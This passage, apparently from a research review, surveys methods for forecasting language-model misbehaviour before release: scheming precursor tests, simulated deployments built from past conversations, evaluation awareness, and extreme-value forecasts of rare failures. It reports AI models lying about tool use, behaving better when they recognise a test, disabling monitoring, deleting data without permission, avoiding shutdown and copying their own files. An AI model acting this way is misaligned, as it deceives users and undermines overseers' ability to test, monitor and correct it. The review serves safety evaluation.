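- **Thresholds.** Apollo looked for pairs of thresholds that would work as an alarm, so that no model below a given precursor score would exceed a given scheming score. It tried a 10-by-10 grid at each level of difficulty. Pairs with few misses existed, but often only because the scheming threshold was so high that the claim was almost trivially true. Many of the more useful pairs missed models.
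- **Order.** A warning test should give higher scores than the test it warns about, so that the alarm goes off first. This was mostly true of the easy and medium versions but not of the hard ones.
- **Linear prediction.** Apollo fitted straight lines to predict scheming scores from precursor scores and found that they explained little of the variation. The easy precursors predicted the easy scheming tests better than the medium or hard ones predicted their counterparts.

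Apollo concludes that the easy precursors were somewhat useful and the hard ones neutral or misleading, which is far short of what a high-stakes decision needs. The hard ones often depended on a single unexpected insight, such as realising that a filter was altering the agent's output. Even capable models missed it and scored zero, so a low score didn't show that a model was unable to scheme.

This research note covers one set of precursor tests, and Apollo considers both those tests and the ones whose results they were meant to predict flawed. Better precursor tests might predict more accurately. But Apollo could choose its thresholds after seeing all the results, which an evaluator with an unreleased model could not do. Apollo recommends testing the dangerous behaviour directly where possible.

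The precursor scores correlated with general capability at 0.82, while the scheming scores correlated at 0.41, which wasn't statistically significant. Apollo considers this consistent with its view that the scheming tests measure both ability and inclination; a precursor can at best predict the ability.

### A likely explanation

The most plausible reason for these failures is that post-training can change a model's tendencies without changing its abilities much. A developer can train a model to refuse blackmail, or accidentally reward it for cheating on programming exercises, while its science and mathematics scores barely change. Capability would then be a poor predictor of misbehaviour, and models in the same family would behave alike only if their post-training was similar. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest that better alignment methods explain the large drops from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5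 and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6.

This explanation is a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by post-training copies of one base model differently and measuring both ability and misbehaviour in each, but none of these studies did. Noise and differences between tests probably also account for some of the weak correlations.

The same model's tendency to misbehave can depend heavily on wording, which is indirect evidence that this tendency is hard to infer from a general capability score. In PropensityBench, OpenAI's o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 15.8% of scenarios when the tool's name sounded harmful and in 59.3% when it sounded harmless, although the instructions gave the same warning both times.

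### What does carry over

Safety tests can predict one another when they measure nearly the same behaviour. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test in 19 models, with an interval from +0.17 to +0.97. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. AgentHarm's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only +0.13. AgentHarm scores therefore give a developer some basis for ranking models by their resistance to jailbreaks, but very little for predicting what the models will do without being asked.

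Knowing a model's tendencies can also help predict its results on individual test items. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the observation that more ability always helps, whereas too much or too little of a tendency can cause failure. Suppose a question asks for the best choice among $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 has the highest expected value, but a very cautious model may choose the certain $10 and a reckless one may choose the 1% chance of $500.

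They therefore give each item a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* for the tendency *θ*, and model the chance of success as

*A* × 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *l*))) × 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*u* − *θ*))).

The first fraction falls towards zero when the model has too little of the tendency, and the second when it has too much. The number *a* sets how sharply they fall, and *A* scales the peak to 1. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had a language model estimate each item's limits from a written rubric. They could then infer a model's *θ* from the items it got right and wrong.

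To test whether tendencies improve prediction, the researchers used 12 models and six existing benchmarks. They trained assessors, which predict whether a model will get a given item right, with and without ratings of how much each item calls for traits such as risk aversion. They scored each assessor by the chance that it ranks an item the model got right above one it got wrong, where guessing scores 0.5. On benchmarks left out of the training data, the trait ratings raised this score by 0.019 on average and helped for 10 of the 12 models. On new items from benchmarks in the training data, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

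The improvement is small, but it appears on unfamiliar tests, where assessors usually predict poorly. These assessors predicted whether models would answer ordinary questions correctly, not whether they would blackmail or cheat, and their training data included other results from the same models. To predict a new model's misbehaviour, an evaluator would still need some record of how that model behaves.

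## Predicting misbehaviour in deployment from past conversations

Before releasing a new model, a developer can run it on conversations that users had with its predecessor and record how it behaves. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it on the company's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

The target model itself writes the replies, so evaluators don't have to infer its behaviour from a related model or a benchmark. The surrogate replaces the deployment, using old conversations instead of new ones and a reconstructed environment instead of the live product. A developer therefore needs a finished or nearly finished model and a large stock of recent conversations to use the method.

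### How the simulation works

To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, Williams and colleagues used conversations with GPT-5.2:

1. They picked user messages at random from GPT-5.2's conversations. They kept each conversation up to and including that message and deleted the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 wrote the next reply, in an environment built to resemble ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searched the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
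4. They fixed a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and graded the replies. The share that the grader flagged was the forecast, so 50 flags in 200,000 replies would mean a forecast of 25 per 100,000.
5. After release, they ran the same graders on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compared the rates.

The share of flagged replies can serve as a forecast because the past conversations are sampled at random. Most safety tests instead use prompts chosen because they cause failures, so a 10% failure rate on such a test doesn't measure how often ordinary users will see one.

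The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how a user would react or what the model would do next. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. An agent that works for hours has many more chances to go wrong than it would in a single reply, and OpenAI says in its account of long-running models that an evaluation should match the length of real runs.

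### The registered forecasts

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, all with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They excluded conversations with attached files and those from business customers, API users and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the measured rates apply only to the remaining traffic.

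They tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful replies, such as harassment or help with violence. The other nine mostly concern deception, such as inventing the output of a tool. GPT-5 did all the grading.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were outcome-blinded, which is a weaker condition than making them before release. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The forecast period (12 to 26 March) had ended by then, but nobody on the team looked at the real rates until 21 April. The main results use the April forecasts. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team made its forecasts retrospectively.

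### How close the forecasts came

Because the rates are low, Williams and colleagues measured error as a ratio, dividing the larger of the forecast and the real rate by the smaller. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 has a twofold error whether the real rate is 5 or 20. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), most errors were within a factor of 2 to 5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5.

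The forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, but a high correlation is easy to achieve here. The real rates range from about 1 to over 300 per 100,000, so any method that predicts a much higher rate for invented facts than for extremist propaganda will produce one. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's real rates.

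Williams and colleagues also tested whether the simulation could predict whether each rate would rise or fall. They compared it with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI reports results on these prompts in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with each release. The comparison covered nine categories of harmful content over three releases, for 27 cases in total. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

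Three of the baseline's six wrong predictions concern extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the baseline predicted no change each time, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the baseline seven. The simulation's ability to detect changes that a test with no failures can't show counts in its favour, but its advantage in the other categories is only two cases.

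The simulation also predicted the rates themselves more accurately than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). To get a rate from Challenging Prompts, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category relating three earlier models' test results to their real rates. Predictions made this way can be far off. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 incidents per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation predicted 12.0. Williams and colleagues don't treat the simulation's advantage as a confirmed result, because they corrected a mistake in the baseline after seeing the real rates.

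### The previous model's rate as a baseline

The other baseline was the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as GPT-5.2. It requires nothing extra if the developer already tracks those rates, and the simulation did not significantly beat it. The table shows some of the forecasts, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
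|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

For the registered test, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast *p* against the real rate *q* by the loss

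−[*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)],

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The simulation had a lower loss than the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The *p*-value for the hypothesis that the simulation was better was 0.6567, which gives the hypothesis no support. The forecasts registered in March and April didn't significantly beat the baseline either.

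A few categories largely determined this result. Under this scoring rule, a twofold error in predicting a behaviour that occurs 300 times per 100,000 replies adds about 100 times as much loss as the same error for one that occurs 3 times. The simulation had its largest advantage in predicting lies about tools and its largest disadvantage in predicting fabricated facts. If fabricated facts were excluded, the simulation would have had the lower average loss. The test therefore can't establish that the two methods are equally good, but it also gives developers no evidence that the simulation is better overall than the free forecast.

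Williams and colleagues emphasise the 11 categories in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was more accurate than the previous rate in eight of these, and in three of the nine that changed less. Large changes matter most to a developer, but this split favours the simulation, because the previous rate is by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group. A developer also can't know before release which categories will change that much.

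A developer can, however, see where the simulation predicts a large change. In eight categories, the forecast rate for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. In five of these, the real rate moved in the predicted direction. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the simulation predicted a fall but the rate rose.

Comparing two simulated rates is safer. For the 92% figure, Williams and colleagues compared simulated rates for the new and old models. If the simulation misses half of each model's harassment, both rates are too low, but the worse model still has the higher rate.

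### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The forecast failed most on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 was 21 times too low. If OpenAI had set a limit of 20 per 100,000, the model would have passed on the forecast and failed on the real rate. Chance can't explain the gap, because OpenAI had about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations to draw on. At the real rate they would contain about 70 cases, whereas the forecast corresponds to three or four.

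Five forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. The largest overestimate, for self-harm, was 1.5 times the real rate.

To find the source of these errors, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation in which GPT-5.4 answered openings from its own real conversations. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / rate on its own openings) × (rate on its own openings / forecast)

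In the first ratio, the model and the mix of conversations are the same, so a difference points to the environment, such as software or tools that work differently in the simulation. In the second, only the openings differ. Suppose the real rate is 30 per 100,000, the simulated rate on the model's own openings is 10, and the forecast, made with older openings, is 15. The environment cut the rate to a third, but the older openings raised it by half, so the forecast is half the real rate. Because errors can partly cancel, a good forecast doesn't prove that the environment is realistic.

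The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have caused at least an eightfold error in the forecast for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, a problem they say they have since fixed.

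A developer can check for this problem before release by having the current model answer openings from its own conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports such a check for GPT-5.4, in which the simulated and real rates still differed. OpenAI describes the pipeline as "still experimental" and says its biases are sometimes significant. It published forecasts for GPT-5.5, including one that about 0.056% of replies would contain harassment. These forecasts don't account for the filters that block some replies in the live product.

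The change in openings mattered less, though all these releases came from one series within eight months. A new feature or a much more capable model could attract requests that no old conversation contains. Using recent conversations probably helps, because the rate for a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from updates to the instructions OpenAI gives its models, so the evidence for using just the latest weeks is only suggestive.

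### Finding misbehaviour nobody was tracking

Forecasters must list the behaviours they will count, and a new model may misbehave in a way that isn't on the list. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared with GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment, it detected the behaviour, so OpenAI could have learned of it before release. For another release, the same method badly underestimated how often the behaviour occurred.

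For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. It had audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind. At a rate of 2.86 per 100,000, a sample of that size would contain 20 cases on average, with about a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. But this supports the prediction only if the audit detects every behaviour that appears at least ten times, and the only evidence for that is a retrospective success with calculator hacking. OpenAI says its simulations can detect failures as rare as about one in 200,000 messages, and rarer failures need other methods.

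### Simulating an agent's tools

The environment is hardest to reproduce for agents. A coding agent may read files, run commands and contact other services hundreds of times in one task, and those files and services may have changed since the original run. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would be dangerous because it could do the damage the developer wants to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model write the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could consult:

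- the original run, so that a repeated command could get the same result;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands safely;
- a database of tool responses from other conversations;
- read-only versions of network services.

To measure realism, researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 was also the simulator, so it may have missed flaws that another model or a person would notice. As a more direct check, the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo its own tasks in simulation, and its rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones.

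OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to a later model. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continued the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor looked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission or disabling a monitoring system. It flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times, a fall of 53%, but Astra searched for credentials more often. The judge chose Astra's simulated run over the original 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so it could sometimes tell them apart. OpenAI warns against applying these results directly to outside customers, who use the agent differently.

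### A version for outside evaluators

Because only the developer has the private conversations, Williams and colleagues tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

Misbehaviour rates predicted from WildChat conversations were too high or too low by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for rates predicted from recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside evaluator could use WildChat to look for large differences between models, but not to decide whether a rate is just above or below a limit.

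Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning, which helps a grader recognise deception. Without that reasoning, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies', because it consists of conversations with ChatGPT.

### Models that recognise a test

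Another advantage of building a simulation from real conversations is that models are less likely than in most safety tests to recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI reported that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, had already influenced the results of alignment tests.

This undermines any surrogate fitted to test results. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, *r*₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and *r*₀ its rate in the others. Then

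test result = *a* × *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *r*₀.

Suppose a model recognises half its tests and misbehaves in 2% of those runs and 10% of the rest. Its misbehaviour rate in testing is 6%, but the rate in deployment would be nearly 10% if the model rarely suspects a test in real use. If its successor recognises 90% of tests and is otherwise the same, the test rate falls to 2.8%, although nothing has improved for users. A surrogate that predicts the 2.8% perfectly will underestimate the deployment rate by more than seven percentage points. More test data won't correct this error, because the model would recognise most of those tests too.

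Some recent results fit this pattern. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% of those where it didn't. The tasks that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways, and suspicion didn't always make the model safer. In one episode, the model decided that it was probably expected to pour a liquid as part of the test, and poured it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that OpenAI's training against scheming reduced covert misbehaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from that awareness. The paper argues that developers should narrow their safety claims once they know that a model's behaviour depends on whether it recognises a test.

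Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each run as a test or real use. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the run as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
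| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

In the simulated deployment, all three rates were within 2.6 times those in real conversations, and the separate copy classified 5.1% of runs as tests. That classification shows only that a model can recognise a test when asked, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The two measures based on reasoning better reflect what the model considered while doing the task, but they miss any suspicion it didn't write down.

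The match was worse for Astra's coding tasks. Its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original runs. The original runs came from several models, so the simulation may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI also found almost identical rates of metagaming in real and simulated runs. When it removed the tasks in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. A reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that tool errors and unexpected file changes arouse suspicion in real use as well as in simulations.

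Awareness of being tested was a much bigger problem in traditional tests of Astra. Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of its runs at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. The true rates of awareness may be higher, since, as Transformer notes, Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than its predecessor did.

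## Extrapolating to failures too rare to appear in a test

If a model answers a billion queries a day, a failure a hundred times rarer than the rarest one OpenAI's deployment simulation can detect would still occur about 50 times a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that, at this scale, behaviour nobody observed during development is likely to become prominent in public use.

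To forecast such failures, an evaluator needs to tell near misses from harmless prompts. An ordinary test can't do this, because it counts a refusal as a pass whether the model had a one-in-a-hundred or a one-in-a-billion chance of complying.

### A line through the highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure that chance directly. They call it the prompt's elicitation probability *p*, the probability that the model's reply to the prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. Their method has five steps:

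1. Estimate *p* for every prompt in the test.
2. Convert each *p* to a risk score, −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. A probability of one in ten billion gives a score of −3.1, 1% gives −1.5, 50% gives 0.4 and 99% gives 4.6.
3. Rank the scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 prompts, about one prompt in 1,000 scores as high as the top one, two in 1,000 score as high as the second, and so on.
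4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(share of prompts above the score) = *a* × score + *b*.
5. Extend the line to deployment scale. If the model will receive *n* prompts, the forecast for the worst of them is the score at which the share is 1/*n*, which is −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

The reason for expecting a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above *x* is

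1 − exp(−e^(−(*x* − *μ*)/*β*)),

where *μ* and *β* set its position and spread. When *x* is large, the inner exponential is a tiny number *ε*, and 1 − exp(−*ε*) is almost exactly *ε*. The logarithm of the share is then close to (*μ* − *x*)/*β*, which is a straight line in *x*.

Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel type by analogy with training. The logarithm of a model's loss changes steadily with the logarithm of training compute, and searching through more prompts for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't prove the line will stay straight. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature further down.

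### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tests about 1,000 prompts and the highest score is −1.5. The line passes through that score with a slope of −2, and the evaluator wants a forecast for the worst of a million prompts. (These numbers are invented.)

1. **Probability in the test.** If −log(−log *p*) = −1.5, then −log *p* = e^1.5 = 4.48, so *p* = e^(−4.48), or about 1.1%.
2. **Change in rarity.** The share falls from one in 1,000 to one in a million. Its logarithm falls by log 1,000, which is 6.91.
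3. **Change in score.** With a slope of −2, the score rises by 6.91/2 = 3.45, from −1.5 to 1.95.
4. **Forecast probability.** Now −log *p* = e^(−1.95) = 0.14, so *p* = e^(−0.14), or about 87%.

With a slope of −3, the score rises by only 2.30, to 0.80. Then −log *p* = e^(−0.80) = 0.45, and the forecast is about 64%. A different sample of 1,000 prompts could easily change the slope this much, because it depends on just ten scores.

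Either forecast would be alarming, yet an ordinary test would probably have found no failures. With the first slope and one reply per prompt, the test would have under a 2% chance of producing even one. If the line holds, a million prompts with one reply each would produce about 100.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on misuse. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each. The researchers drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and used them to forecast the worst prompt in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

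They also forecast the share of prompts with a probability above some threshold, such as 50%, and the chance of at least one failure if each prompt gets one reply. Their baseline was a normal distribution fitted to all the scores instead of just the highest. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast quantity | Line through the top ten scores | Normal distribution |
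|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. But 72% of the worst-prompt forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large misses must account for much of the average. These misses matter less than their size suggests, because many of the probabilities were tiny, some as low as 10^(−40), and the average errors were all below 2 percentage points. The higher figure in Anthropic's summary, 86% within a factor of ten, applies to forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000.

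The line underestimated the worst prompt's probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. It therefore tended to overestimate it, which is the safer error, although Jones and colleagues point out that an unbiased method would underestimate half the time.

For most of these tests, *p* was the probability that the model would output one fixed sentence containing a dangerous fact. Computing it takes a single pass through the model, but it ignores other ways to state the same fact. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and counted how many contained a key term. The forecasts for the worst prompt were off by 17 percentage points on average. They were right in three cases out of four about whether the worst probability would exceed 50%.

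A second set of tests concerned misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a business might give its assistant, and the target model answered multiple-choice questions under them. Some answers involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's own files elsewhere. The method's average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. When no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability of the bad answer above 50%, the method's error was 14 points and the baseline's was 18. The method's advantage was therefore smaller in the cases where a developer would need a forecast.

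The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, because checking longer ones would have required millions of prompts. A forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion would have to extend six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues also drew test and deployment prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts in response to the model.

### Three sources of error

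Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out why such forecasts miss. For the highest score in deployment, the signed error (the real score minus the forecast) is approximately

*G* − *T* − *C*.

*T* is noise in the ranks, *C* comes from curvature in the tail of the scores, and *G* comes from kinds of input that the test lacks.

Random variation in how rare the highest-scoring prompts really are usually makes the forecast too high, so the signed error is negative on average. The method treats the top score of 1,000 as the one-in-1,001 prompt, but its true rarity, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is about one in 1,780. The tenth-highest score is much closer to its assumed rarity, at one in 105 instead of one in 100. The ten scores therefore span a 17-fold range of rarity on average, but the method assumes a tenfold range and so overestimates how quickly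 scores rise with rarity.

If the tail is straight and the deployment is ten times the size of the test, the line overshoots on average by 0.79 times the rise in score per unit of log rarity. In the worked example with a slope of −2, the overshoot is 0.4, so the forecast for the worst of 10,000 prompts would be 24%, when 12% would be more typical. Schwarzer and Niekum show that a different rule for assigning rarity to the ranks can remove this average bias, but a single forecast can still be too high or too low because the scatter remains.

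**Curvature** makes a straight line overshoot when scores rise more and more slowly among rarer prompts, so the signed error is negative. When scores rise faster and faster, the line falls short and the error is positive. Fitting the line to, say, 100 scores instead of ten reduces the noise in the ranks, but the line then covers a longer stretch of the tail and may fit the far end of the tail worse.

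**Missing kinds of input** make the forecast too low, so the signed error is positive. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual attack that works much better than the rest. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such attacks, while a deployment of a million prompts will contain about 100. If the test contains none, all ten points on the line come from ordinary prompts. If scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones, a forecast based only on common prompts can't predict the rare scores, however well it fits the line.

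Differences between the test and deployment prompts have a similar effect. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, drawing the test prompts only from the mildest kind of attack raised the squared forecast error from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two sets of prompts can have almost identical overall score distributions but differ by any amount in the tail. A developer therefore can't rule out this error by showing that the test prompts resemble deployment prompts on average.

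### Eleven models on toxic prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They defined the risk as the probability that a model's reply would begin with a word from a list of offensive terms. They tested eleven models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, and fitted each line on 44 prompts. They repeated every forecast with 200 random draws of prompts and took the median error.

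For each of the eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. The table shows the ratio of the real worst probability to the forecast at the deployment size where the forecast for that model was furthest below the real value.

| Qwen3 model | Under-prediction | Gemma 3 model | Under-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 8 times | 0.27 billion parameters | 55 times |
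| 1.7 billion | 46 times | 1 billion | 5 times |
| 4 billion | 26 times | 4 billion | 34 times |
| 8 billion | 26 times | 12 billion | 160 times |
| 14 billion | 28 times | 27 billion | 246 times |
| 32 billion | 19 times | | |

The forecast error doesn't rise or fall steadily with model size. The two largest Gemma models had the largest errors, but the largest Qwen model had the second-smallest error in its family. A developer therefore can't measure the under-prediction on a small model and use it to correct the forecast for a large one.

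Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. The prompts probably explain part of the difference from the WildChat results. In their misuse tests, one model generated all the prompts about a given substance from a single instruction, so there may have been few rare kinds of prompt. WildChat's prompts come from many users with different aims. The test sets also differed in size, since 44 prompts is less than half the smallest set Jones and colleagues used.

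The size of the test can also change whether forecasts are too low or too high. In a separate analysis, Schwarzer and Niekum used the smallest Qwen3 model and a similar score for offensive words, always with a deployment ten times the size of the test. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. They suspect forecasts are too high when scores level off near an upper limit beyond the range of the test, though their checks didn't confirm this for the offensive-word score. A fixed safety margin added to every forecast would be too small in some of these cases and unnecessary in others.

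These results come from one dataset and cover only the first word of a reply, which is a poor measure of how harmful the whole reply is. They are still good evidence that the method can badly underestimate risk on natural prompts.

### Training a model to have a predictable tail

To make forecasts more accurate, Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecaster. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. Each time, they fit the line on the test set, measure its error on the simulated deployment, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the squared error. After enough rounds, the highest scores should lie close to the line.

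Training could also make the forecast more accurate by making the model more dangerous, since raising the test scores can correct a forecast that is too low. This happened when the researchers trained without a safeguard and always split the prompts the same way. The forecast improved, but the highest probability of the bad behaviour rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore applies an adjustment for a prompt only if it would lower that prompt's risk. They also penalise changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

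They tested the method on a password game in which a small Qwen3 model must keep a secret while users try to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were optimised attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually had none, while a deployment of 891 usually had at least one. Training with this method reduced the squared error of the forecasts on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model to leak less, or correcting the forecasts afterwards using past errors, each reduced it by a factor of less than 6. The method also lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, about as much as training against leaks did.

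In a second setting, an agent crossed a grid that was full of traps in rare layouts. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for higher reward reduced it just as well, by a factor of 15.

Natural prompts were harder. The first models trained on toxic WildChat prompts stopped giving usable replies and produced mostly asterisks, so Schwarzer and Niekum don't count the better forecasts for those models as evidence for the method. A gentler version tries to straighten the tail while keeping the scores near their original values. On WildChat, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, which makes the typical error about 1.8 times smaller. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. In the password game, the gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4.

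A forecast that was 100 times too low might become about 13 times too low if the typical improvement on WildChat applied. That helps, but the forecast still wouldn't be safe to rely on. The largest model trained this way had 8 billion parameters.

The method also requires scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts during training, so a developer must run some large tests first. It saves money only if the developer later needs forecasts for many new sets of a similar kind. An outside evaluator who can't retrain the model can't use it.

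Training against a risk score can also make the score less informative. In the password game, for example, a model could keep the password out of the first word and reveal it later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first word, and the trained model leaked it in none. A developer who trains a model this way would need similar checks that were not used in training.

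### Predicting many attempts from a few

Some failures are rare only because each attempt is unlikely to succeed. An attacker who can repeat a prompt thousands of times may eventually get a harmful reply. Evaluators then need to predict pass@*k*, the share of a fixed list of tasks on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

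The usual approach is to measure this share for small *k*, plot it on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows why that works badly. All the points come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much noisier than others. The relationship may also become straight only at values of *k* larger than those measured. In the paper's tests, the line sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

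They instead estimate how *p* varies across tasks, assuming that it follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*. They choose the parameters that best fit the successes and failures on each task, then average 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* over the fitted curve.

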